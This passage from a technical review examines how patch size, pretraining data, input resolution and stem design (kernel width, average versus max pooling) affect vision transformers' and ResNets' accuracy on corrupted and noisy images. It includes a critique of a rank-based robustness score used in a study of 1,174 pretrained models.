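Pretraining data affects accuracy on corrupted images far more than patch size does. Pretraining ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M instead of ILSVRC-2012 raises its ImageNet-C accuracy by 26.8 points, while halving the patch size never adds more than 5.1 points in any ViT. The large ViTs do worse than the base ones on both clean and corrupted images when pretrained on ILSVRC-2012 alone, but much better when pretrained on JFT-300M.

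Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that, with enough pretraining data, either a bigger model or a smaller patch improves performance, and note that a smaller patch requires more computation. The smaller patch also helps after pretraining on ILSVRC-2012 alone, but the large ViT then gains only 1.6 points on ImageNet-C, compared with about 5 points after pretraining on either larger dataset.

### How much of the gain is clean accuracy

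The five ResNets in the same study provide a trend line for each pretraining set. For JFT-300M, a least-squares fit gives

$$\text{predicted ImageNet-C accuracy} = 63.4 + 2.5 \times (\text{clean accuracy} - 83.8)$$

The slope is 2.3 for ImageNet-21k and 1.9 for ILSVRC-2012. The last two columns below give each ViT's effective robustness, measured from the line for its pretraining set.

| Pretraining set | Size | Clean gain, p = 32 to 16 | ImageNet-C gain | Effective robustness, p = 32 | Effective robustness, p = 16 |
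|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC-2012 | Base | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| ILSVRC-2012 | Large | 5.3 | 1.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | Base | 2.7 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | Large | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| JFT-300M | Base | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| JFT-300M | Large | 2.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Every ViT lies above the ResNet line, and in all six pairs the model with larger patches lies further above it. Clean accuracy therefore predicts a larger gain from smaller patches than the models achieve. The gap between the predicted and actual gains generally shrinks as the pretraining set grows. For the large ViTs, it falls from 8.3 points with ILSVRC-2012 to 1.6 with JFT-300M.

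The ILSVRC-2012 rows are the least reliable, because both models with 32-pixel patches are less accurate on clean images than any of the ResNets, so the line has to be extended beyond the ResNet data. The large JFT-300M pair almost certainly differs in training time as well as patch size. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the ViT, lists clean accuracies of 86.3% for ViT-L/16 after 7 epochs on JFT-300M and 87.1% after 14, while ViT-L/32 reaches 84.4% after 7. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures match the 14-epoch ViT-L/16 and the 7-epoch ViT-L/32.

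Image resolution may explain part of the shortfall. The public ImageNet-C files are 224×224 pixels, so they must be enlarged for a model with 384-pixel inputs. Most of the clean photographs are larger and keep more detail. A model with small patches can use that detail on clean images but not on corrupted ones, which would lower its effective robustness even if it handled the corruptions as well as a model with larger patches.

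Patch size has different effects on other tests in the study. On images whose texture conflicts with their shape, models with 32-pixel patches do better in all six pairs, as ResNets with large patches did. But they do worse when an attacker picks the most damaging of 2,511 combinations of shift and rotation.

### A smaller patch or a larger model

ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 need similar amounts of compute, so comparing them shows whether extra compute helps more when used for smaller patches or for a larger model. On a 224×224 image, they need 17.6 and about 15 billion FLOPs, respectively. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that pretraining them on JFT-300M for seven epochs each took 224 and 196 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations).

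When pretrained on JFT-300M, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 have almost equal accuracy on clean images, at 84.1% and 84.4%. ViT-L/32, which has the larger patch, is 3.2 points better on ImageNet-C with slightly less compute. This pair is the study's closest match on both clean accuracy and compute.

With less pretraining data the result reverses, and ViT-B/16 beats ViT-L/32. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 leads by 3.0 points on clean images and 0.8 on corrupted ones. With ILSVRC-2012 alone, it leads by 6.7 and 4.5 points. ViT-L/32 has more than three times as many parameters, and the 1.3 million images in ILSVRC-2012 are probably too few to train them well.

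### Patches from 32 to 8 pixels without extra data

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, tested smaller patches on models trained only on ImageNet. They used 224×224 images, which avoids most of the problem with enlarged images. They trained each model with and without SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), which lowers the training loss across a neighbourhood of the weights instead of at a single point. SAM roughly doubles the computation in each training step.

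The table gives clean and ImageNet-C accuracy, with ImageNet-C again averaged over 19 corruption types. The FLOP counts use the transformer block formula given earlier and include the patch layer.

| Model | FLOPs (billions) | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32 | 1.1 | 68.4 / 43.3 | 70.5 / 46.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 4.6 | 74.4 / 46.5 | 78.1 / 53.0 |
| ViT-S/14 | 6.1 | 74.8 / 47.2 | 78.8 / 54.2 |
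| ViT-S/8 | 22.4 | 76.0 / 47.1 | 81.3 / 55.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 4.4 | 69.5 / 44.0 | 73.6 / 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.6 | 74.6 / 46.6 | 79.9 / 56.5 |

Reducing the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels multiplies the compute of the small ViT by almost five. With SAM, the smaller patches improve results by 3.2 points on clean images and 2.6 on corrupted ones. Without SAM, the gains are 1.6 and 0.6 points.

When models use similar amounts of compute, the best patch size depends on what that amount is. At about 4.5 billion FLOPs, ViT-S/16 beats ViT-B/32 on clean and corrupted images, whichever way they are trained. At around 20 billion FLOPs, when the models are trained with SAM, ViT-S/8 is 1.4 points better than ViT-B/16 on clean images but 0.9 points worse on corrupted ones, although it uses 27% more compute.

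The ViT's lead on ImageNet-C over ResNets of similar clean accuracy also shrinks as patches get smaller. With SAM, ViT-S/16 is half a point less accurate than ResNet-101 on clean images but 1.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-C. ViT-S/8 has nearly the same clean accuracy as a ResNet-152 of double width (81.3% and 81.1%) and is only 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet-C.

Chen, Hsieh and Gong also trained MLP-Mixers, which use the same patch layer as a ViT but replace attention with small fully connected networks that mix information across tokens. Cutting the patch size from 16 to 8 took several times more compute and brought almost no benefit on corrupted images. Without SAM, it raised the clean accuracy of the small and base Mixers by 1.4 and 2.2 points but lowered their ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.0 and 1.8 points. With SAM, ImageNet-C accuracy rose by less than half a point.

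### Why the ViT and ResNet results are compatible

Larger patches reduced corruption error in Wang and colleagues' ResNets but increase it in the ViTs. The results differ because Wang and colleagues held compute nearly constant. A ViT-B/32 has the same 12 blocks as a ViT-B/16, so doubling the patch size removes about three quarters of the compute, and the ViT-B/32 makes more errors on both clean and corrupted images.

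The ResNet and ViT results agree at equal clean accuracy. P16 gave the ResNets several points of effective robustness, and 32-pixel patches give the ViTs more than 16-pixel patches do. The JFT-300M comparison between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 resembles the ResNet experiment most closely, because the compute saved by larger patches is used elsewhere in the network. The model with larger patches also does better on corrupted images in that comparison.

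With ImageNet alone, however, the ResNets gained from larger patches at equal FLOPs, while ViT-B/16 beat ViT-L/32. The ResNet comparison covered patches up to 16 pixels and the ViT comparison covered 16 to 32, so an intermediate patch size may be best when data is scarce. The extra ResNet blocks also added far fewer parameters than going from a base to a large ViT.

### Single-pixel patches and models for many patch sizes

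Recent studies have taken patches well below 8 pixels but have measured mainly clean accuracy. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* used Adventurer, a network whose compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, because attention between single pixels is so expensive. On 224×224 images, the base-size Adventurer reached these clean accuracies:

| Patch size | Tokens | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
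| 16 | 196 | 82.6 |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6 |

Two thirds of the gain comes from the first halving of patch size. One training epoch takes an estimated 0.45 hours on an A100 GPU at p = 16 and 115 hours at p = 1. For a base-size DeiT, the estimates are 0.36 and 968 hours.

To test whether longer token sequences help by themselves, the researchers also kept p = 16 and added tokens by interpolating between the existing ones. This raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the gain from smaller patches comes from fine detail in the image. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression damage that same detail, so accuracy on clean photographs poorly predicts accuracy on corrupted ones. The study reports results for ImageNet classification, segmentation and object detection, but not for ImageNet-C.

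Smaller patches do not always help, even on clean images. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) reports that p = 6 gave small gains for a very large increase in compute, and that performance dropped at p = 4. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of medical images, accuracy on one dataset peaked at p = 4 and fell at p = 2 and p = 1, while on another it kept rising as patches shrank to single pixels.

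*FlexiViT* (2022) trains a single ViT for many patch sizes by changing the size at random during training and resizing the patch layer's weights to fit. The trained model needs less computation with large patches but is more accurate with small ones. The base model's clean accuracy is 75.0% at p = 48, 84.0% at p = 20 and 85.1% at p = 8. The model would suit a corruption test well, since every patch size shares one set of weights and one training run. The reported results cover other shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R (paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes), but not ImageNet-C.

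Other models mix patch sizes within one image. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (Choudhury, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the Adaptive Patch Transformer (APT), which uses large patches for uniform areas and small ones for complex areas. It measures complexity by entropy, which reflects how varied the pixel values are. *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers* (Gupta, Dandurand and colleagues, 2026) replaces this rule with SPLIT, a small network that learns which patches to divide.

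Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on images with added Gaussian noise, using a large ViT with 14- and 28-pixel patches. Without noise, both methods used 53% as many tokens as cutting the whole image into 14-pixel patches would.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | SPLIT accuracy | SPLIT tokens | APT accuracy | APT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7 | 53% | 87.5 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 84.9 | 54% | 85.3 | 75% |
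| 0.20 | 80.1 | 59% | 79.3 | 95% |

Noise makes every part of an image look complex, so APT divides more patches as the noise gets stronger. At the strongest noise it uses almost the full set of small patches and is still 0.8 points less accurate than SPLIT. The extra tokens may have helped so little partly because APT's transformer had adapted to a shorter token sequence. Gupta and colleagues did not test a model with uniform 14-pixel patches on the noisy images.

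## Gaussian noise tested on 1,174 pretrained models

A simple calculation favours large patches more clearly for Gaussian noise than for any other corruption. Averaging many pixels cancels most of their random error, and a larger patch has more pixels to average. Kim et al. developed this argument in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025). They tested 1,174 pretrained models on noisy ImageNet photographs and recommended larger stem kernels, smaller input images and average pooling.

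The paper's results don't support its advice on patch size as stated. In every pair of ViTs that differed only in patch size, the one with smaller patches classified more noisy images correctly. Larger patches did better only when the compute they saved went into a bigger model that had also seen more pretraining data. The evidence for using smaller input images is stronger, and the evidence for average pooling is the strongest of the three.

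### Noise level and rank difference

The models come from timm, a public library of pretrained image networks. For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues drew the standard deviation of the noise from a range of 0.2 to 0.44 of the full pixel scale (51 to 112 grey levels out of 255). The ImageNet-C code, as adapted in the machine-learning toolkit YAMLE, uses standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for its five severities of Gaussian noise. The weakest noise in the study is therefore slightly stronger than severity 3, and the strongest exceeds severity 5.

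To score robustness, the researchers ranked all 1,174 models by accuracy on clean images and again by accuracy on noisy ones. The rank difference is

$$\text{RankDiff} = \text{rank with noise} - \text{rank without noise}$$

A model that moves from 50th to 20th place has a rank difference of −30, and a more negative number is meant to indicate a more robust model. For readability, the tables here reverse the sign and give the number of places gained.

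The next table covers the six pairs of supervised ViTs at 224×224 pixels that differ only in patch size. AugReg and AugReg2 are timm's labels for training recipes with tuned data augmentation and regularisation. Each cell lists the result for the smaller patch first. The drop and the share of clean accuracy kept are calculated from clean and noisy accuracy.

| Model and training | Patch sizes | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop | Share kept | Places gained |
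|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AugReg, ImageNet | 16, 32 | 79.15, 74.90 | 62.21, 58.44 | 16.9, 16.5 | 78.6%, 78.0% | 375, 506 |
| Base, SAM, ImageNet | 16, 32 | 80.24, 73.69 | 57.13, 51.33 | 23.1, 22.4 | 71.2%, 69.7% | 169, 353 |
| Small, AugReg, ImageNet-21k | 16, 32 | 81.39, 76.00 | 62.43, 57.14 | 19.0, 18.9 | 76.7%, 75.2% | 165, 443 |
| Base, AugReg, ImageNet-21k | 16, 32 | 84.53, 80.71 | 71.19, 65.31 | 13.3, 15.4 | 84.2%, 80.9% | 65, 327 |
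| Base, AugReg, ImageNet-21k | 8, 16 | 85.80, 84.53 | 73.50, 71.19 | 12.3, 13.3 | 85.7%, 84.2% | 27, 65 |
| Base, AugReg2, ImageNet-21k | 8, 16 | 86.22, 85.10 | 76.09, 74.50 | 10.1, 10.6 | 88.3%, 87.5% | 42, 107 |

The larger patch gained more places in the ranking in all six pairs, but the smaller patch was 1.6 to 5.9 points more accurate on noisy images and kept a larger share of its clean accuracy in every pair. The larger patch lost slightly fewer points of accuracy in three pairs, by at most 0.8 points, and more in the other three.

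The paper's tables include eight more such pairs, whose models take 384-pixel inputs or are CLIP models, which first learn to match photographs with captions. In all eight, the model with the smaller patch was more accurate on noisy images, by 0.6 to 7.2 points.

### Why a model can gain places without resisting noise

The rank score is misleading because models' results are closer together on clean images than on noisy ones. With AugReg training on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/32 was 4.25 points and 213 places behind ViT-B/16 on clean images, and 3.77 points and 82 places behind on noisy images. The difference of 131 places equals ViT-B/32's lead on the rank score (506 against 375), so that lead reflects the spacing of the other models far more than any resistance to noise.

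The score can even be higher for the model that noise hurt more. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/32 was 3.82 points behind ViT-B/16 on clean images and 5.88 points behind on noisy ones, so noise hurt it more. But the gap in rank between them fell from 462 places to 200, so ViT-B/32's score was 262 places higher.

A model's rank on clean images also limits how many places it can gain on noisy ones. ViT-L/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining ranked 141st on clean images, so it could gain at most 140 places. It rose to 55th with a noisy accuracy of 76.62%, a gain of only 86 places. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of eight ViT-B/16 models with different pretrained weights. The one trained on ImageNet alone gained 375 places and reached 62.21% on noisy images. One of the CLIP models lost 74 places but reached 70.81%, so it would be the better choice for classifying noisy photographs.

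Kim and colleagues defend the score in an appendix. They assume that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise gets stronger, so that model i has accuracy

$$A_i(\tau) \approx p_i - \rho_i \tau$$

at noise severity τ, where p is clean accuracy and ρ is the rate of loss. Two models then swap places at

$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{p_i - p_j}{\rho_i - \rho_j}$$

and the rank difference counts these swaps. A model gains a place whenever it overtakes one that loses accuracy faster, and drops a place whenever a slower loser overtakes it.

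This is correct, but the count depends on how many fragile models start just above the one being scored. ViT-B/32 can lose accuracy faster than ViT-B/16 and still overtake more models, because it starts lower and has more of them within reach. The advice in the appendix is to compare pairs of architectures rather than interpret the absolute score, but this doesn't help when the two start hundreds of places apart. Counting swaps within the 14 pairs is more informative, and the model with the larger patch never overtook its partner.

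The paper ends by recommending ViT-B/32 at 224 pixels with ImageNet-21k pretraining as an example of a robust base-size model. It scores 3.8 points lower than the matching ViT-B/16 on clean images and 5.9 points lower on noisy ones, but uses about a quarter of the compute.

### ViT-S/16 against ViT-B/32 at equal compute

That saving is the better argument for a large patch, because the saved compute could go toward a wider model. Comparing ViT-S/16 with ViT-B/32 can test this. PromptLayer's *vit_small_patch16_224.augreg_in1k*, a copy of timm's description of the model, gives 4.3 billion multiply-adds for ViT-S/16, and Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch32_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k* gives 4.4 billion for ViT-B/32. These counts seem to leave out the comparison of token pairs in attention. With that included, the transformer block formula gives 4.6 and 4.4 billion, so the two models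 are still within about 5% of each other.

| Training data | ViT-S/16, clean and noisy | ViT-B/32, clean and noisy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 78.84, 59.22 | 74.90, 58.44 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 81.39, 62.43 | 80.71, 65.31 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-S/16 beat ViT-B/32 by 3.9 points on clean images and 0.8 on noisy ones. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/32 trailed by 0.7 points on clean images but led by 2.9 on noisy ones. On ImageNet-C, ViT-L/32, the larger model with larger patches, likewise beat ViT-B/16 only after pretraining on the largest dataset.

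A second matched pair shows the same pattern. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B/8 and ViT-L/16 had almost identical clean accuracy, at 85.80% and 85.84%. ViT-L/16 was 3.1 points more accurate on noisy images and used fewer FLOPs, about 61 billion compared with 78 billion for ViT-B/8.

These pairs are matched on clean accuracy and compute, but not on parameter count. ViT-B/32 has 88.2 million parameters and ViT-S/16 has 22.1 million. Tests in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* suggested that compute may predict a ViT's performance better than parameter count does, which supports matching on compute. Still, the extra width seems to explain most of the difference in accuracy under noise. ViT-S/32, which has the same pretraining and patch size as ViT-B/32, reached 57.14% on noisy images, 8.2 points lower than ViT-B/32.

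Larger patches may also contribute. A line through ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining, extended slightly downwards, predicts a noisy accuracy of about 60.5% at the clean accuracy of ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 actually scored almost 5 points higher. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but the direction matches the ImageNet-C results for pretrained ViTs, where larger patches also gave higher effective robustness alongside lower accuracy.

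### Input resolution

Lowering the input resolution from 384 to 224 pixels reduces accuracy on clean images but usually not on noisy ones. The paper's main table has 12 pairs of models that differ in input size, ten at 224 and 384 pixels and two at 256 and 384. In each pair, the 384-pixel model had higher clean accuracy, by 0.7 to 4.5 points, but its noisy accuracy was lower in nine pairs and higher in three. The table here shows the six pairs trained with AugReg on ImageNet-21k.

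| Model | Clean accuracy, 224 and 384 pixels | Noisy accuracy, 224 and 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 75.46, 78.42 | 40.34, 30.50 |
| ViT-S/16 | 81.39, 83.80 | 62.43, 62.25 |
| ViT-S/32 | 76.00, 80.48 | 57.14, 57.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.53, 85.99 | 71.19, 70.89 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80.71, 83.35 | 65.31, 63.72 |
| ViT-L/16 | 85.84, 87.08 | 76.62, 76.23 |

Apart from the tiny model, the changes under noise are small. A 384-pixel input needs about three times the compute but brings little or no gain on heavily noisy images. This finding, unlike the advice on patch size, holds for accuracies as well as ranks.

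Kim and colleagues explain it with a theorem about shrinking images. Smoothing a noisy image and then shrinking it by a factor s leaves each pixel with noise energy proportional to 1/s². Going from 384 to 224 pixels shrinks the image by a factor of 1.71, which leaves about 34% of the noise energy.

This explanation requires the noise to be in the image before resizing. If the software adds the noise afterwards, both inputs have the same noise in every pixel and the theorem doesn't apply. The paper does not state whether its tests added noise before or after resizing. Camera sensor noise comes before any resizing, so the theorem fits that case well.

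Raising the image resolution also makes each patch smaller relative to the scene. A 16-pixel patch on a 384-pixel image covers the same part of the scene as a patch about 9 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels resembles ViT-B/8 at 224. The two have similar clean accuracy (85.99% and 85.80%), but the 224-pixel model was 2.6 points better on noisy images. Finer patches therefore cannot account for all of the weakness at 384 pixels.

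### The noise gain of an averaging filter

The argument for larger patches starts from a single output of the stem. Suppose a filter has weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ and each pixel $x_i$ carries independent noise $\eta_i$ with variance σ². The output is

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

The second sum is the noise that gets through. Its average is zero, and because the noise values are independent, their variances add:

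$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_i w_i \eta_i\right) = \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

The noise gain is this variance divided by σ², which is the sum of the squared weights, or the squared norm of the filter. A filter that averages a k×k square has k² weights of 1/k² each, so its gain is

$$k^2 \times \frac{1}{k^4} = \frac{1}{k^2}$$

The gain in noise variance is 1/256 at k = 16 and 1/1024 at k = 32. Averaging over a 16×16 patch would reduce a noise standard deviation of 0.32, the middle of the range in the ImageNet tests, to 0.02, and averaging over a 32×32 patch would reduce it to 0.01.

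Kim and colleagues extend the result to other smoothing filters. They assume that the filter's response at spatial frequency r stays below

$$\phi_k(r) = (1 + \beta k r)^{-1-\delta}$$

for some positive constants β and δ. Such a filter passes coarse patterns and suppresses fine ones, and the range of frequencies it lets through shrinks in proportion to 1/k. An image has two dimensions, so the area of that range shrinks as 1/k². White noise has equal energy at every frequency, which means that the noise gain has an upper bound of C/k², with a constant C that depends only on β and δ. In a simulation with averaging filters, the measured gain was 0.00389 at k = 16 and 0.00097 at k = 32, as the formula predicts.

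### Signal, detail and trained patch filters

With ImageNet training, ViT-B/32 lost 16.5 points of accuracy and ViT-B/16 lost 16.9. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B/32 lost more than ViT-B/16. If moving from 16 to 32 pixel patches only removed three quarters of the remaining noise energy, it would be like halving the noise in the photograph, and ViT-B/32 would lose far less accuracy than ViT-B/16. The calculation is right, so the assumptions about the stem must be wrong.

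The filter also reduces the signal. Noise gain alone can't measure robustness, because multiplying every weight by ten raises the gain a hundredfold without changing what the network can learn from the output. Robustness depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. In the table, a square region is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the region lies within one patch or fills it.

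| Width of the bright region | Ratio after a 16-pixel average | Ratio after a 32-pixel average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 5 | 10 |
| 16 pixels | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 pixels | 1.25 | 0.6 |

Averaging over a 32-pixel patch instead of a 16-pixel one halves the noise. A region that fills the larger patch keeps its full brightness difference, so its signal-to-noise ratio doubles. If the region fits inside the smaller patch, the larger average retains only a quarter of the brightness difference that the smaller one does, so the ratio halves.

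Later layers can also do the averaging. Four 16-pixel tokens cover the same area as one 32-pixel token, and their mean has a noise gain of 1/1024. A transformer with small patches can therefore get the benefit of a large patch by averaging tokens in uniform regions, while keeping them separate elsewhere. This may be why smaller patches did better in every direct comparison.

Trained patch layers are not averaging filters. The 768 filters of ViT-B/16 can together preserve all the information in a patch. If they were orthogonal and of unit length, each would have a noise gain of 1 rather than 1/256, and all the noise would reach the tokens. The researchers checked their smoothing assumption on averaging and Gaussian filters, which satisfy it almost by design, but did not measure the filters of a trained patch layer.

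ViT-B/32 differs because its patches hold 3,072 numbers and its tokens only 768, so the patch embedding layer has to discard at least three quarters of the possible patterns in a patch. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all of these patterns, so about three quarters of it would disappear. Photographs concentrate their energy in coarse patterns, and a layer that kept those would lose much less signal. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan) links robust features to low-frequency patterns with a high signal-to-noise ratio, which fits this account.

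Such forced compression could explain why larger patches do better at equal clean accuracy, but it doesn't predict noisy accuracy across models. ViT-S/16 has to discard half the patterns in each patch and ViT-B/16 doesn't have to discard any, yet ViT-B/16 kept a larger share of its accuracy with both training sets (78.6% against 75.1% with one, and 84.2% against 76.7% with the other).

The paper's account of CLIP models has the same gap. CLIP preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.26 before the patch layer, while many supervised ViTs divide by 0.5. Kim and colleagues show that the smaller divisor raises the upper limit on a network's sensitivity to noise by a factor of up to 1.91, but it enlarges signal and noise equally.

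The effect itself looks real. On a dataset of pet photographs, fine-tuning one CLIP ViT-B/16 with the larger constant raised its accuracy on noisy images from 76.3% to 87.2%. The cause is probably how the pretrained weights respond to the change of scale, which the bound doesn't describe.

### Wider stem kernels in ResNet-50

The pretrained models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained ResNet-50s with different stem kernels and input resolutions. They used five small datasets: Oxford-IIIT Pet (7,000 images), Caltech-101 (9,000 images of objects), FGVC-Aircraft (10,000), Caltech-UCSD Birds (12,000) and Stanford Cars (16,000). They trained each network from random weights for 200 epochs on clean images, with five random seeds per setting. The test noise was milder than on ImageNet, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.22.

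Wider kernels and smaller images both raised accuracy under noise on these datasets. The paper plots the results without tabulating them and describes the error on noisy images as falling roughly quadratically, in line with the theory.

This is better evidence than the rank scores because the team controlled the training and changed one thing at a time, but it concerns a different stem. ResNet-50's first convolution has a stride of 2 pixels, and the paper mentions no change to that stride, so a wider kernel presumably means more overlap between neighbouring windows. In a ViT, a larger patch means a larger stride and fewer tokens. The ResNet result is therefore more comparable to the overlapping windows that lowered mCE in DeiT-S and Swin-T, and it is weak evidence on whether ViT-B/32 should beat ViT-B/16.

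Compute was not constant either. The number of multiply-adds in the first convolution grows with the square of the kernel width, and widening the kernel from 7 to 14 pixels at 224×224 would add about 0.35 billion to a network that needs 4.1 billion. The paper gives no clean accuracies for these runs, so it is also unclear how much of the gain remains at equal clean accuracy.

### Convolutional stems of different widths

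Another set of runs compares stems more directly, although the paper presents it as a test of pooling. The researchers trained several published variants of ResNet-50 on the same five datasets. ResNet-50-C replaces the 7×7 convolution with three 3×3 convolutions of 32, 32 and 64 channels, and ResNet-50-S uses 64, 64 and 128 channels. All three networks in the table downsample in the same way between stages. The table gives their test accuracies under noise.

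| Dataset | 7×7 convolution | Three 3×3, narrow (C) | Three 3×3, wide (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 41.8 | 34.0 | 22.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 49.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.3 | 26.1 | 5.5 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 26.1 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 42.2 | 40.5 | 28.5 |

The narrow stack did about as well as the 7×7 convolution on four datasets. On the pet photographs it was 7.8 points worse, but its results there varied by about 10 points between seeds. Small convolutions in a ResNet stem thus did not help under noise, just as they helped little on ImageNet-C.

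Doubling the width of the stack lowered accuracy on noisy images by 8 to 21 points. The researchers attribute the weak results of both C and S to strided 1×1 convolutions in the shortcuts, which sample the grid without smoothing. Those layers cannot explain the gap between C and S, because both have them. A wider stem passes more channels of fine detail to the rest of the network, and noise could pass through with that detail. The paper does not list these variants' accuracy on clean images, so it is also possible that the wide stem trained badly on so few images.

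Smoothing in the shortcuts helps. ResNet-50-D has the same stem as ResNet-50-C but uses average pooling in the shortcuts, and it was 1.3 to 12.7 points more accurate under noise. Fixed blur filters in the shortcuts also gave the largest gain in clean accuracy on ImageNet.

### Average and max pooling in the stem

After its first convolutions, a ResNet stem halves the grid's height and width with a max pool over 3×3 windows. Averaging nine values with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² would leave an error variance of σ²/9. The maximum is biased upward because it favors values that the noise has raised. In a flat region, its expected value is 1.49σ above the true value, and its mean squared error is 2.56σ², about 23 times that of the average.

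Replacing the max pool with an average pool adds no weights and almost no compute. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50-D both ways.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, max and average | Noisy accuracy, max and average |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 85.3, 84.8 | 47.8, 53.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 80.5, 81.6 | 59.8, 61.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 68.8, 69.6 | 31.5, 44.8 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 67.3, 65.9 | 26.0, 31.1 |
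| Stanford Cars | 84.8, 83.2 | 54.8, 55.3 |

Noisy accuracy rose by 0.5 to 13.3 points, while clean accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points in either direction. The standard ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101-D also improved on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 15.8 points. This is the study's closest result to a gain at equal clean accuracy and equal compute.

The theory explains only part of the results. Nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one fixed value from each window, has an error of σ² and should beat max pooling in flat regions. In the standard ResNet-50, however, the two were about equal except on Stanford Cars, where nearest-neighbour pooling led by 4.7 points. The noise is also not independent at this point in the network, because neighbouring outputs of the first convolution share most of their input pixels. Averaging must therefore remove less noise than the formula gives.

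Most of the benefit of average pooling seems to come from the stem. A ResNet-50 with average pooling in every downsampling layer scored within a point of one with average pooling in the stem alone. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, a blur filter at the max pool brought no consistent gain. Those networks blurred the output of the max pool, which cannot remove the upward error that taking the maximum introduces. ImageNet-C also averages over many corruptions, and nobody appears to have tested the average-pool stem on it.

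### Blur, weather and digital corruptions

Kim and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise. They chose it because many small disturbances add up to something close to it and because it is common in real sensors. The ICML 2026 listing adds "Against Gaussian Noise" to the title of *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, which describes the scope better. The averaging argument can still be used to predict the effects of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C.

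Shot noise behaves much like Gaussian noise. Its variance is proportional to brightness, so within an evenly lit area, averaging over k×k pixels divides the variance by k². Impulse noise is harder to remove because it replaces a fraction q of the values with black or white. Averaging reduces the random part but leaves a shift of q(½ − x) in a region of brightness x, whatever the patch size. At the strongest severity, q is 0.27, so a region of brightness 0.9 would average about 0.79.

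Strong Gaussian noise has a similar flaw in ImageNet-C because the code cuts off values below black and above white. In a black area, noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 then averages to about 0.15 instead of zero, however many pixels are averaged.

Pixelation should barely change the output of an averaging filter. At its strongest, it replaces each 4×4 block with the block's mean, so the average over any patch made of whole blocks stays the same. JPEG compression stores the mean of each 8×8 block separately and discards mostly fine variation, which a wide average would remove anyway.

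Blur leaves little fine detail for a filter to suppress, so smoothing the image again can't help much. Averaging doesn't alter a change in brightness. Contrast reduction shrinks all differences between pixels by the same factor, to a twentieth of their original size at the strongest severity, and affects wide and narrow filters alike. Fog adds broad, cloudy patterns, which mostly remain after averaging over 16 or 32 pixels.

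Tian and colleagues' per-corruption results fit these expectations fairly well. With the 18-pixel window, DeiT-S improved more on pixelation, JPEG compression and noise than its gain in clean accuracy predicts, and less on blur and weather. However, that test covers overlap at a fixed stride, not larger patches.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise also made networks more robust to corruptions they had never seen. But such training changes the weights of every layer, whereas a wider average in the stem only filters the network's input.

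Averaging in the patch layer also doesn't seem to be the main reason that transformers do well on corrupted images. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) compares ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on extra weakly labelled photographs. The two models have similar clean accuracy (81.43% and 81.18%), but ViT-B/16 has higher ImageNet-C accuracy (58.85% against 52.03%). If that lead came from the 16-pixel patches filtering out noise, it should be largest on the noise corruptions, but it was larger on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise.

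## Convolutional and patch stems under adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst small image changes an attacker can find. An attack alters each batch of training images within a small bound to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered images.

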